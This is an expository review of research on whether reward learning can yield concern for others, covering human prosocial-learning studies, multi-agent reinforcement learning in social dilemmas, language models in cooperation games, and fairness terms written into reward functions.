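The effect has held up, within limits. In an online version with imaginary shocks, reported in *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, people chose the less painful option in 46% of trials when a stranger would suffer and in 37% when they would suffer themselves. Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017) replicated the original result in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, but also found that people were unwilling to accept pain themselves so that someone else could benefit. Crockett's own participants gave only 20% of their winnings to charity. Participants seem to care much more about not profiting from another person's pain than about that person's welfare in general. This concern refers to oneself because it is about one's own actions toward another person, but that doesn't make it a concern for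 one's own payoff.

Crockett's group later ran the task with 28 people in a brain scanner. Those most reluctant to profit from the receiver's pain showed a weaker response to money gained by hurting the receiver in the dorsal striatum, part of the brain's reward circuitry. Differences in their response to the receiver's pain didn't predict their choices. This suggests that people who refuse ill-gotten money may find it less rewarding, rather than wanting it as much as anyone and holding themselves back. This interpretation is tentative because it rests on a correlation in a small sample.

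People's judgements of others don't always match what they do themselves. In *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (2025), people also traded money against shocks, and those less motivated to help tended to blame others more hypocritically. Condemning harm is therefore weak evidence that someone will give anything up to prevent it.

### Learning which acts help someone else

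In the shock experiments, people already knew what each option would do. In *Neurocomputational mechanisms of prosocial learning and links to empathy*, Lockwood, Apps and colleagues (2016) had participants learn by trial and error which choices won rewards, sometimes for themselves, sometimes for another person and sometimes for nobody. Participants learned to win rewards for the other person, but more slowly than for themselves. More empathic participants learned faster for the other person. When the reward was for someone else, activity in the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain, tracked prediction errors.

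So a prediction error in one person's brain can track a reward that goes to someone else. This doesn't settle why the participants cared whether the other person won. A hedonist would say they cared because they enjoyed seeing the other person win.

In *Increased Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Activity in Adolescence Benefits Prosocial Reinforcement Learning*, more empathic participants were also better at winning rewards for others, but they had lower learning rates. They changed their estimates less after each result, which meant that each estimate drew on more results. This can work better when rewards are noisy.

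Studies of brain damage give stronger evidence about causes than brain scans do. *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* (2025) compared 28 people who had damage to that region with 21 who had damage elsewhere and 124 healthy people. Relative to how they learned when nobody benefited, people with damage to the region were less accurate than the other two groups at winning rewards for another person, and they learned less when results were better than expected. *Anterior cingulate cortex* (Lockwood, O'Nell and Apps, 2020) discusses monkeys that could no longer learn new ways of helping after surgeons removed their anterior cingulate cortex, but still performed the helpful acts they had already learned. The brain processes involved in learning to help may therefore differ from those that keep an animal helping.

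Lockwood's group has also tested the two-system account by having people learn to avoid shocks for themselves and for a stranger. Neuroscience News' *Automatic Decision-Making Prevents Us Harming Others* reports that people relied more on model-free learning when the stranger was at risk. This fits Cushman's proposal that experience attaches bad values directly to harmful acts. But it doesn't answer Ayars, because people can learn to avoid a choice that brings a stranger shocks without judging that choice to be wrong.

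### Paying toddlers to help

Giving young children toys for helping can make them help less later, although rewards should increase helping if it is a learned response. In a 2008 study by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, children of about 20 months had the chance to help an adult, for instance with something out of reach. Those who helped received a toy, praise or nothing. When the adult later needed help and no rewards were given, the children who had received toys helped less than those who had received nothing. Praise did not have this effect.

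Simple reinforcement learning doesn't predict this. Suppose helping is worth h to a toddler and the toy is worth t. While she gets toys for helping, the value of helping rises towards h + t. When the toys stop, it should fall back towards h, its value for the children who never got toys. It shouldn't fall below h unless the toys have changed how rewarding helping itself is, or what the child thinks she is doing. The usual explanation is that she now sees helping as something one does for toys. This was one small experiment, and other explanations are possible, but it shows that "reward" can mean two different things. It can mean an object, like the toy, that the child sees, expects and can work for, or it can mean a learning signal, an event in her brain that changes what she will do next even if she doesn't know it exists.

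Payment may also change how adults help. *The bright and dark sides of egoism* reanalysed brain scans of 31 people who chose to help either out of empathy alone or with a money bonus added. Regions associated with feeling another's pain were more active without the bonus, while a region associated with working out what others think and overcoming selfish impulses was more active with it. Inferring motives from brain activity is risky because most regions have several functions, but the pattern is at least consistent with the results from toddlers.

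So the finding doesn't show that reinforcement corrupts concern for others. A child whose brain uses a playmate's relief as a learning signal hasn't been paid to help. For a machine, whether reward resembles payment depends on whether the machine represents the reward and works for it. We can't infer that it does just because its designers trained it on reward.

### Learning a moral point of view

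So far reward learning has explained some aversions and preferences, but not moral judgement. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, thinks general learning processes can produce moral judgement without an inborn moral faculty. To avoid assuming a particular moral theory, he lists features that moral evaluation should have under most theories: it should be impartial, general, consistent, independent of special authority, and able to guide thought and action. These features apply to science too, but morality is distinguished by a non-instrumental concern with harm and benefit to anyone affected.

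Railton begins his case for the power of learning with rats. When a rat rests after exploring a maze, its brain replays routes through the maze, including short cuts it has never taken or been rewarded for. He argues that infants map the social world by similarly general processes, and that these maps can lead them to moral judgments that go beyond the norms of their community. A child who has learned only that she mustn't hit her brother might work out for herself that it is wrong to hit the new boy at school.

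This makes it plausible that people can learn impartiality and consistency in roughly the way they learn anything else. Concern about harm is harder to explain this way. Railton follows David Hume, who thought that sympathy lets us simulate what it is like to be someone else, and that this makes us feel moved by what happens to them. If so, learning to care about harm requires both an accurate model of other people and a tendency for simulated suffering to feel bad.

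Learning can change that tendency to some extent. *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning* found that people's empathy for someone in pain rose or fell after they watched others respond with more or less empathy. A reinforcement learning model closely predicted these changes. *Therapeutic modulation of empathy* (2026) reviews evidence that the brain circuits behind empathy mature slowly, remain changeable throughout life, and are influenced partly by dopamine pathways. These findings concern how much empathy people feel and don't show that anyone could learn empathy from nothing.

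Julia Haas makes a similar case and applies it to machines. In a talk summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help*, she argues that the mind assigns value as well as reasoning and feeling, the two things we usually think it does. People assign value even when deciding where to look, and what they value can be as concrete as food or as abstract as justice. If moral thinking rests on the same capacity, reinforcement learning can help to explain it and perhaps to build it. *Passing the Moral Turing Test* concludes that designers could use such principles to make artificial systems that pass a moral version of Turing's test, and sketches a simulated world in which an agent weighs profit against fair dealing.

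Haas gives a good reason to think that reward learning can attach value to fairness. But "value" here may mean only predicted reward, as with the robot. An agent could also pass a behavioural test of morality by predicting what its judges want.

### Where the first rewards come from

Each of these accounts needs something to be rewarding or aversive before learning starts. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto tested many reward functions on simulated agents and measured each agent's fitness by how much it ate. In one world, the food was inside boxes. The most successful reward functions rewarded agents for opening boxes as well as for eating, although opening a box does not by itself increase fitness. Evolution could have made a baby's smile pleasant and its crying painful to a parent for the same kind of reason. The parent would then have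 an other-regarding reward from the start, whatever its evolutionary purpose.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher in AI safety, thinks that human kindness depends on inborn rewards of this sort. In his view, circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem supply social instincts, and the rest of the brain learns from the rewards these circuits generate. Nobody yet knows in detail how the circuits work. He warns that a machine that learned like a brain but lacked these instincts might understand people very well without caring about them. His view is speculative, but it fits the finding that toddlers help others at 14 months. It also fits Cushman's proposal that hitting becomes aversive to a child because it makes the victim cry, since a child could learn this way only if the crying already bothered her.

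The human evidence therefore supports a limited inference about machines. People learn from prediction errors, and some come to give up money to spare a stranger pain, so learning from reward doesn't by itself make an agent pursue only its own payoff. But people probably don't start out rewarded only by their own gain, and no experimenter can raise a child without whatever social rewards evolution supplied. Designers can, however, reward a machine only for its own gain and see what it learns.

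## Can an agent rewarded only for its own gain learn to act fairly?

An agent rewarded only for its own gain can learn to cooperate if cheating would lose it more reward later than it gains now. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player always scores higher by defecting, getting 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. Mutual cooperation gives the players equal shares and leaves both better off than mutual defection, so it can serve as a rough stand-in for fair behavior.

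### When cooperation pays

Suppose the same two players meet round after round, and one of them never forgives. It cooperates until the other defects, and from then on it always defects. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. Let T be the 5 that tempts a player to defect, R the 3 from mutual cooperation and P the 1 from mutual defection. A self-interested partner with discount factor γ compares two returns:

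Cooperate for ever: R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ)

Defect now: T + γP + γ²P + … = T + γP/(1 − γ)

(After defecting, the partner can't do better than P in each round, because cooperating with someone who always defects earns 0.) Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if R/(1 − γ) ≥ T + γP/(1 − γ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives R ≥ T − γ(T − P), and therefore

γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs, the threshold for γ is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At a γ of 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. At 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4. The calculation doesn't include the other player's payoff.

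Selfish players lose their reason to cooperate if both know which round is the last. In a ten-round game without discounting, cooperating throughout against grim trigger earns 30, but defecting in round ten earns 27 + 5 = 32, because the other player has no later round in which to retaliate. If both players see this, both will defect in round ten whatever happens before. A player then does better by defecting in round nine, which earns 24 + 5 + 1 = 30, than by waiting until round ten, which earns 27 + 1 = 28. The same reasoning applies to round eight and so on back to the first, so both players defect in every round and earn 10 each. Experimenters who want to give selfish players a reason to cooperate therefore hide which round is the last, for instance by tossing a biased coin after each round to decide whether to play another.

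Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derived a version of the threshold for programs that use Q-learning, a method that stores an estimated return for each action in each situation. In their game, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, and the threshold is c/b. They also found that grim trigger breaks down among very patient agents that rarely try anything new. A more forgiving strategy, which returns to cooperation after both players have defected, was more robust but works only if γ exceeds c/(b − c). If b is four times c, the two thresholds are 0.25 and 0.33.

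A discount factor above the threshold lets cooperation last once it exists, but does not guarantee that learners will find it. Mutual defection is also stable, because a player who starts cooperating alone only loses by it. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained pairs of Q-learners with a discount factor of 0.99 on payoffs for which the threshold is only 0.33, and both players learned to defect every time. Geng and colleagues simulated agents that did escape defection, helped by the random fluctuations of learning from small samples.

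### Apples and wolves

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating takes a single move, but outside the laboratory people usually have to learn both whether and how to cooperate. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built two simple video games in which agents had to learn both. They trained pairs of agents on these games, rewarding each agent only for its own success.

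In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove its rival for a while. Hitting the rival earns nothing in itself. The researchers varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed out, and trained the agents for 40 million steps. Agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce or removed rivals stayed out for a long time, and much less when apples were plentiful.

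In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey. When one catches it, every wolf nearby gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The larger this bonus, the more often the wolves hunted together. Some pairs met first and then hunted, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

More patient agents defected more in both games. This need not contradict the threshold, because patience only makes later rewards count for more. In Gathering, aggression brings those rewards, since firing takes time now but leaves the apples to the shooter afterwards. Patience favours cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because the partner retaliates. Larger neural networks also made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues think this is because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder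 to learn than hunting alone.

Peaceful behavior in Gathering is therefore weak evidence of anything like fairness. An agent can pick apples while almost ignoring its rival, so its restraint may have nothing to do with the rival's interests.

### Partner choice, reputation and sanctions

Selfish agents learn to cooperate when others can avoid those that defect. In the main experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, each agent in a population chose a partner after seeing what every other agent had done in its last game. The pair then played one round of the prisoner's dilemma, and the payoffs were the only reward.

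At first almost all the agents defected. After about 2,500 episodes they had learned to pick partners who had just cooperated, and to exploit them. This gave cooperators more games, and so more chances to earn. From about 5,000 episodes, agents increasingly answered defectors with defection, and exploitation fell. By 10,000 episodes, about 90% of the partners they chose had cooperated in their previous game, and after 15,000, both agents cooperated in a large majority of games. Most agents now played something like tit for tat, copying the partner's last move. When the researchers paired agents at random instead, the agents learned to defect and kept defecting.

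Agents were less likely to choose one that had just punished a defector by defecting against it, because it looked like a defector itself. In the third of the four phases that the researchers distinguish, agents that always cooperated earned the most, partly because other agents kept defectors in check to their own disadvantage.

Reputation could extend the same incentive to strangers. Geng and colleagues analysed a rule that gives players a good reputation for cooperating and a bad one for defecting. If players see a partner's reputation with probability q, cooperating only with partners in good standing is stable when γq > c/b. If the benefit b is five times the cost c and players see reputations half the time, γ must exceed 0.4.

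Here too, agents can fail to learn the cooperation that the formula allows. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, gave ten Q-learners a norm that theorists consider especially effective, under which an agent earns a good reputation by cooperating with good agents and refusing to cooperate with bad ones. Reputations were always visible and the discount factor was 0.99. When cooperating gave the recipient five times what the cooperator gave up, the norm made almost no difference. Even at ten times, cooperation reached only about 40%. A good reputation helps an agent only if others act on it, and the agents mostly learned to defect before that happened.

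Two changes helped the agents learn to cooperate. When the researchers fixed two of the ten agents to cooperate only with partners in good standing, the other eight learned to do the same. The researchers also added a reward for how well an agent's policy would do against a copy of itself, which raised cooperation to as much as 75%. This extra reward is still based on the agent's own payoff, but in an imagined game where everyone behaves as the agent does, so it builds in something close to the golden rule.

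*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) similarly shows that an agent's behavior depends on the agents around it. The study mixed selfish learners with learners that had various moral rewards, in populations of 16 whose members could choose their partners. Some of the moral types steered the selfish ones towards cooperation. A selfish agent may therefore behave well only because agents with other rewards make it worthwhile.

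Sanctions can also teach agents to follow rules whose benefits are hard to discover. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) examines when agents learn to obey norms and punish violations. An earlier version, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), describes a foraging game in which some berries are poisonous but do their harm only later, so agents struggle to connect the harm with the berry. If other agents punish anyone who eats one, agents learn to avoid the berries more easily because the penalty comes sooner than the harm. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry also helped agents learn to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and improved results in the middle stages of training, apparently because it gave them practice in following rules.

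In that work the designers decided which acts counted as violations, whereas *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) left this to the group's own punishments. Each agent saw a public record of who had punished whom, and trained a classifier to predict what the group would punish. It got a bonus for punishing in line with the prediction and a penalty twice as large for punishing against it. The agents were therefore rewarded for more than their own gain, although the bonus didn't depend on anyone else's welfare.

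In one game, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so a group does best by planting a single colour. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half get it from green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. Over 20 runs, groups with the classifier settled on one colour more consistently and earned more reward in total, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment. They didn't punish less than other groups, so the gain must have come from whom they punished.

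However, some groups settled on planting blue, which no agent preferred. If a few agents happened to plant blue early on and punish those who planted nothing, the classifiers learned to label blue as approved, and the agents' later punishments kept the group planting it. The agents had learned what the group punished, regardless of whether the rule was fair or even useful to them.

### Language models in the same games

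Researchers now test language models on these dilemmas too. The results show how the models act when cooperation is advantageous and when it isn't. But they are weak evidence about what agents learn from egocentric reward, because developers train these models on vast amounts of text and many kinds of reward.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models in four dilemmas. In single games without any further arrangement, all of them defected, including those that did not reason step by step before answering. The researchers then gave them four possible reasons to cooperate:

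- playing repeatedly with the same partner
- meeting new partners who could see their record
- delegating the choice to a mediator, whose plan was public and could depend on who else had delegated
- signing contracts that moved payments between players according to what they did

Contracts and mediation worked best. Cooperation through repetition fell sharply when the models faced varied partners. In a simulated population where higher-earning models became more common, cooperation under these arrangements rose. The models' stated reasons for most of their choices included self-interest.

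Other results are more favourable to the models, though they come from repeated play, where cooperating can benefit the player. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) entered language models in a tournament against 240 classic strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models did about as well as the best strategies, and sometimes better. They tended to start by cooperating, retaliate when provoked and then forgive, and they adjusted within a few rounds when an opponent switched strategy. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), the combination of repeated interaction and competition between groups sustained cooperation in two of the three models tested.

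*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models would give up some of their own payoff to uphold a norm. They could contribute to a common pot and choose whether to join an institution whose members could use part of their payoff to punish free-riders. Models trained to reason at length tended to free-ride. Models often calculated their self-interest when they failed to cooperate and reasoned about the group when they cooperated. Reasoning can't fully explain the free-riding, because Tewolde and colleagues saw models defect in single games without it.

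### Producers and scroungers

A selfish reward can even lead to conduct that looks like obedience to a moral rule. In Shiravand and André (2024), *Human-Like Moral Decisions by Reinforcement Learning Agents*, one agent, the producer, decides whether to make something, and the other, the scrounger, decides whether to take it. Chance assigns the roles afresh in each round. The payoffs below are invented, but they have the same order as those in the study:

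| | Producer | Scrounger | Average of the two roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing produced | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Produced and left | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Produced and taken | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

Two selfish agents that learn a separate value for each action end up producing nothing. The scrounger learns that taking earns 5 rather than 1, and the producer then learns that producing earns 0 rather than 1. If each agent's reward is the sum of both payoffs, the producer learns to produce and the scrounger learns to take, which gives the largest total.

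The odd case pairs a selfish producer with a scrounger that counts both agents' payoffs. In a single round, taking the goods is worth 5 in total to this scrounger and leaving them is worth 4, so it takes them, and the producer stops producing. Shiravand and André then let the agents credit current rewards to decisions they had made as scrounger in earlier rounds. Leaving the goods now got credit for the production that followed, and the scrounger learned to leave them. It had learned from rewards that leaving them worked out better in the long run, but an observer who saw it refuse to take another's property, even when taking it would do more good in total in that round, might conclude that it was following a rule against theft.

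That scrounger's reward was partly other-regarding, but a second experiment used only selfish agents. They assigned values to whole patterns of play, such as "produce when you are the producer and take when you are the scrounger", rather than to single actions. After each round, an agent used only its own payoff to update the value of the pattern that the two players' actions had formed. These agents reached whichever outcome gave the largest total payoff. In the standard game, the producer produced and the scrounger took the goods. When the researchers changed the scrounger's payoff so that leaving the goods gave the larger total, the producer still produced but the scrounger left them.

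The last column of the table shows why. An agent that is producer and scrounger equally often earns, on average, half the total from each pattern. It earns 2.5 from producing and taking, compared with 2 from producing and leaving, so its own interest coincides with the common interest. If taking earned the scrounger only 3, the agent's average from producing and taking would drop to 1.5, and producing and leaving would earn it more.

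Selfish reward can produce an impartial result, but here the researchers supplied much of the impartiality by giving both agents an equal chance of each role and making them evaluate what the pair did together. An agent that was always the scrounger would value producing and taking at 5, however badly the producer did.

### Have these agents only learned that fairness pays?

The agents may have learned only that fairness increases their reward. Alternatively, a habit or internal representation that once increased it may persist and become a concern of its own, as Allport thought the sailor still longed for the sea after he no longer needed the wages.

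The agents' conduct closely follows their incentives, which fits the first reading. They defect under random pairing and fight when apples are scarce. The language models that defect in single games cooperate under contracts, and mostly give self-interested reasons for what they do. But in the partner-choice experiment, the researchers trained one population with a choice of partner and another without it, so the comparison doesn't show whether agents that had already learned to cooperate would keep doing so after losing the incentive.

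There is some evidence that learned peaceful behavior can persist. To measure payoffs in the game Gathering, Leibo and colleagues matched peaceful agents trained when apples were plentiful against aggressive agents trained when apples were scarce. The peaceful agents didn't try to remove their rivals, although doing so would have given them time alone with the apples. Habit is enough to explain this, since the agents' policies were no longer being updated, and the researchers say that their model covers only cooperation "by habit".

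Agents that are still learning can also keep cooperating when it no longer benefits them. Geng and colleagues found that Q-learners may do so in single games, where defection always earns more reward, if they begin with optimistic enough estimates and choose at random less than a fraction 1 − √(c/b) of the time, where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit. If the benefit is four times the cost, that fraction is one half. The agents cooperate because they try too few alternatives to correct their estimates, and they stop when they explore more, although their behavior might look like principle from outside.

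The classifier in Vinitsky and colleagues' agents comes closer to an internal representation of a norm, but it lasted because the researchers froze it partway through training. The frozen classifier stayed fairly accurate for the rest of training, so the group's punishments had not drifted far. When the researchers let the classifier keep learning, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. They suggest that the classifier may have forgotten how to treat misbehaviour that had become rare.

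*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests measuring how intrinsically motivated someone is to follow a norm by how sensitive their compliance is to external reward. This is useful for people, but those who comply out of habit or ignorance would score as well as those who comply out of concern. For these agents, the information they have is more revealing. When an agent in the partner-choice experiment decides whether to cooperate, it sees only its partner's last move. It doesn't know how the partner is faring, so it could play tit for tat forever without coming to care about the partner's share.

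The first reading is therefore much better supported for the simple learners, although "learned that fairness pays" slightly overstates what they have learned. A Q-learner stores a high value for cooperating with a cooperator, but it need not represent why the value is high. If the reasons a language model gives are its real ones, a model that works out its payoffs before choosing is more like Brunero's Alice, who wants her father to be healthy because of what she believes will follow.

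The second reading remains possible for an agent that can represent how others fare and was trained where dealing fairly always increased its own reward. If such an agent had a concern for equal shares, egocentric reward would not remove it as long as acting on it never reduced the agent's reward, as in the ultimatum game with a veto. But egocentric reward would not favour the concern either, and none of these experiments tested whether one had formed.

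## What do agents learn when fairness or harm is part of their reward?

To get an agent to act fairly, designers can write fairness into its reward function instead of making fairness profitable. For example, the egalitarian proposer in the ultimatum game receives a reward equal to its own share minus the gap between the two shares. Training should then favour even splits whether or not the other player can reject the offer. It is less clear whether the resulting agent values fairness or has only learned that fair behaviour earns reward.

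### Inequity aversion

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published a general version of the egalitarian's reward. They suggested that some people dislike having less than others and also dislike having more, though usually not as much. This is called inequity aversion. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, later turned it into a reward for learning agents. With two players, the formula is:

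U = r₁ − α × max(r₂ − r₁, 0) − β × max(r₁ − r₂, 0)

Here r₁ is the player's own payoff and r₂ is the other player's. α (alpha) is the penalty for each unit the player is behind, and β (beta) is the penalty for each unit it is ahead. With more than two players, the formula averages the penalties from comparing the player with each of the others.

Suppose a proposer divides ten units and the other player has no veto. Its reward for four possible offers is as follows:

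| Offer | Proposer's lead | Reward if β = 0.25 | Reward if β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Every unit the proposer gives away costs it 1 but reduces its lead by 2, which saves it 2β in penalties. Giving is therefore worthwhile only if 2β is more than 1. If β is below 0.5, the proposer keeps all ten units, and if β is above 0.5, it splits them evenly. (It never gives away more than half, because it would then lose units and also pay the penalty for being behind.)

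When β is exactly 0.5, every offer from zero to five is worth 5, but no value of β makes an offer of two or three the single best choice. But people do make such offers. Hughes and colleagues cite experiments in which most people gave between 10% and 50% of the money in the dictator game, the version without a veto. The formula can explain why some people share and others don't, but it is too simple to explain how much each person gives.

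It also leaves out some inequality that a fair-minded observer would notice. Suppose an agent has 5 units and two other agents have 8 each. The average penalty is α × (3 + 3)/2 = 3α. If the others have 6 and 10 instead, the penalty is α × (1 + 5)/2, which is still 3α, even though the other two are now unequal. The reward is other-regarding, since it depends on what the others get, but it compares them only with the agent. It therefore falls short of the impartial point of view that Railton thinks moral evaluation needs.

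### Inequity-averse agents in longer games

In a video game, two agents rarely get a reward at the same moment. An agent that has just eaten an apple would count as ahead, even if it had been losing all game. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade:

e(now) = γλ × e(one step earlier) + r(now)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ (lambda) is a second number that controls the fading. Each agent could see every other agent's running total.

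They got their strongest results with α at 5 and β at only 0.05. A proposer with a β this small would keep all ten units, but in the longer games an agent is penalized at every step until its lead has faded. If γλ were 0.95, the penalties for being one apple ahead would add up to 0.05 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 0.05 × 20 = 1, the full value of the apple.

Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two games. In Cleanup, the agents eat apples from a field, but waste builds up in the water supply and eventually stops apples from growing. Cleaning earns no reward, so each agent does best if the others clean while it eats. Agents rewarded only for their own apples failed to find a good outcome for the group. When all five also had the penalty for being ahead, which the researchers loosely call guilt, two of them regularly cleaned up large amounts of waste. Cleaning lets the others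 eat more, which quickly reduces the cleaner's lead. The penalty for being behind, which they call envy, didn't help.

In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and never grow back in a patch that the agents have stripped bare. Agents can also fine one another, which takes 1 reward from the agent that imposes the fine and 50 from its target. Guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent in a group of five could keep the apples growing by fining the others for taking too many. The fines wasted a lot of reward.

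The envious agent's reward depends on how its apple count compares with the others', not on whether the apples will run out. It would reduce its own penalty by fining a rival even if there were plenty of apples for everyone. The agent protects the group's food supply, but we can't infer from this that its evaluations are about the group's welfare.

Timing also mattered, since the benefits disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalties. They think inequity aversion works as an early warning, because the penalty arrives when an agent acts selfishly, long before the apples run out. So one effect of the fairness term is to help agents learn what serves the group in the long run, much as early punishment helped agents avoid the slow-acting poisonous berries.

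Guilty agents are also easy to exploit, so cooperation in Cleanup required nearly the whole group to have the penalty. But guilty agents gave apples away in a simulated dictator game, so guilt did more than help them find a better long-term plan for getting apples.

### Rewards based on moral theories

In 2020, Haas proposed a different way to study fairness. An agent in a gridworld, a simple simulated world laid out in squares, would learn to weigh money against fairness in a version of the ultimatum game. Researchers would compare its play with people's, and could later add other considerations, such as honesty. The proposal is theoretical and does not report an agent that learned to be fair. Haas accepts that the ultimatum game can track fairness without explaining how fairness works. An agent can also make fair offers without caring about fairness, as the selfish proposer showed.

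Other researchers have trained agents on rewards based on moral theories. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, paired Q-learners for 10,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and two similar games. Some were selfish, and others had one of these rewards:

- **Utilitarian:** the sum of both players' payoffs, after the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare.
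- **Deontological:** −5 for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise 0. Deontological theories judge acts by whether they conform to duties or rules.
- **Equality:** 1 minus the gap between the payoffs divided by their sum, so that equal payoffs earn 1.
- **Kindness:** 5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting.

The last two are meant to represent virtues. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. The rewards are then:

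| Agent's reward | Both cooperate | Only the other defects | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Deontological | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

(The deontological row assumes that the other player cooperated in the previous round. If it defected, every entry in the row is 0.)

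The utilitarian, deontological and kindness agents cooperated in every run, both with one another and with selfish agents, who exploited them every time. The utilitarian agent cooperates even with a defector because doing so gives a total of 5 rather than 4 (see the table), and its reward doesn't depend on which player gets the payoff. The deontological agent could have defected against a defector without any penalty, but it cooperated anyway, so its rule doesn't fully explain what it learned to do.

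The "kindness" reward depends only on the agent's own move, so the agent would get the same reward for cooperating even if cooperation hurt the other player. Despite its name, the reward isn't other-regarding. It isn't egocentric either, because it doesn't depend on the agent's own payoff in the game.

The equality agent did less well. Mutual cooperation gives both players 3 and mutual defection gives both 2, so the agent gets the same reward for either outcome. It always settled into mutual defection with selfish agents, and did so in half of the runs with a copy of itself. It also exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs, although its reward for doing so was only 0.4 rather than 1. Tennant and colleagues found that it was still learning and would slowly come to cooperate with longer training. Within the 10,000 rounds, though, it produced less equality than the agents not rewarded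 for equality.

The selfish agents' behaviour depended on the game. In Stag Hunt, where a selfish player does best by cooperating with a cooperator, they cooperated with the utilitarian, deontological and kindness agents in more than half the runs. Those three agents again cooperated with one another every time.

Three different rewards produced the same conduct, so we couldn't infer an agent's reward from its play, let alone what it valued. A utilitarian reward also doesn't guarantee that the agent represents anyone's welfare. These agents saw only the two moves from the previous round. The utilitarian agent's table stores an estimate of the total payoff for each move, but doesn't separate the other player's share from the agent's own. The agents in Cleanup and Harvest at least saw how well the others were doing, so they had the information they would need to care about them.

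### An incentive or a concern?

A designer who adds a moral term to a reward also has to decide how much weight to give it. If the weight is too small, the agent will get more reward by ignoring the moral term. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) showed how to calculate a large enough weight.

In their example, an agent on its way to work finds litter blocking its path. It can throw the litter aside, which is quick but may hit another agent, or carry it to a bin. Its individual reward is 20 for arriving and −1 for each step before that. Its ethical reward is 1 for putting the litter in the bin and −1 for hitting the other agent.

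The method first finds every policy that would be best for some weight on the ethical reward. In this case there are three. One throws the litter aside without regard for the other agent, one never hits the other agent but earns only half of the available ethical reward, and one always uses the bin. The table gives the expected return from each part of the reward, followed by the combined return for three weights:

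| Policy | Individual return | Ethical return | Weight 0 | Weight 6 | Weight 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws litter aside | 4.67 | −0.50 | 4.67 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Avoids hitting anyone | 1.43 | 0.12 | 1.43 | 2.15 | 2.39 |
| Always uses the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 2.03 | 2.51 |

To find the smallest sufficient weight w, they compare the most ethical policy with the next most ethical one. Using the bin is better if

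0.59 + 0.24w > 1.43 + 0.12w

This simplifies to 0.12w > 0.84, so w must be greater than 7. They chose 7.1, and an agent trained by Q-learning did learn to use the bin. (When they report this run, they print the weight as 0.71. This is presumably a slip, because at 0.71 throwing the litter aside would still be the best policy.)

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that in any finite environment where ethical behavior is possible, a large enough weight on the ethical reward makes the best policy ethical. "Ethical" here means following the designer's norms and earning as much reward as possible for acts the designer considers praiseworthy. The proof can't show that the designer chose the right norms, or that one number can capture everything that matters morally. It also applies only to the best policy, which a real learner may not find.

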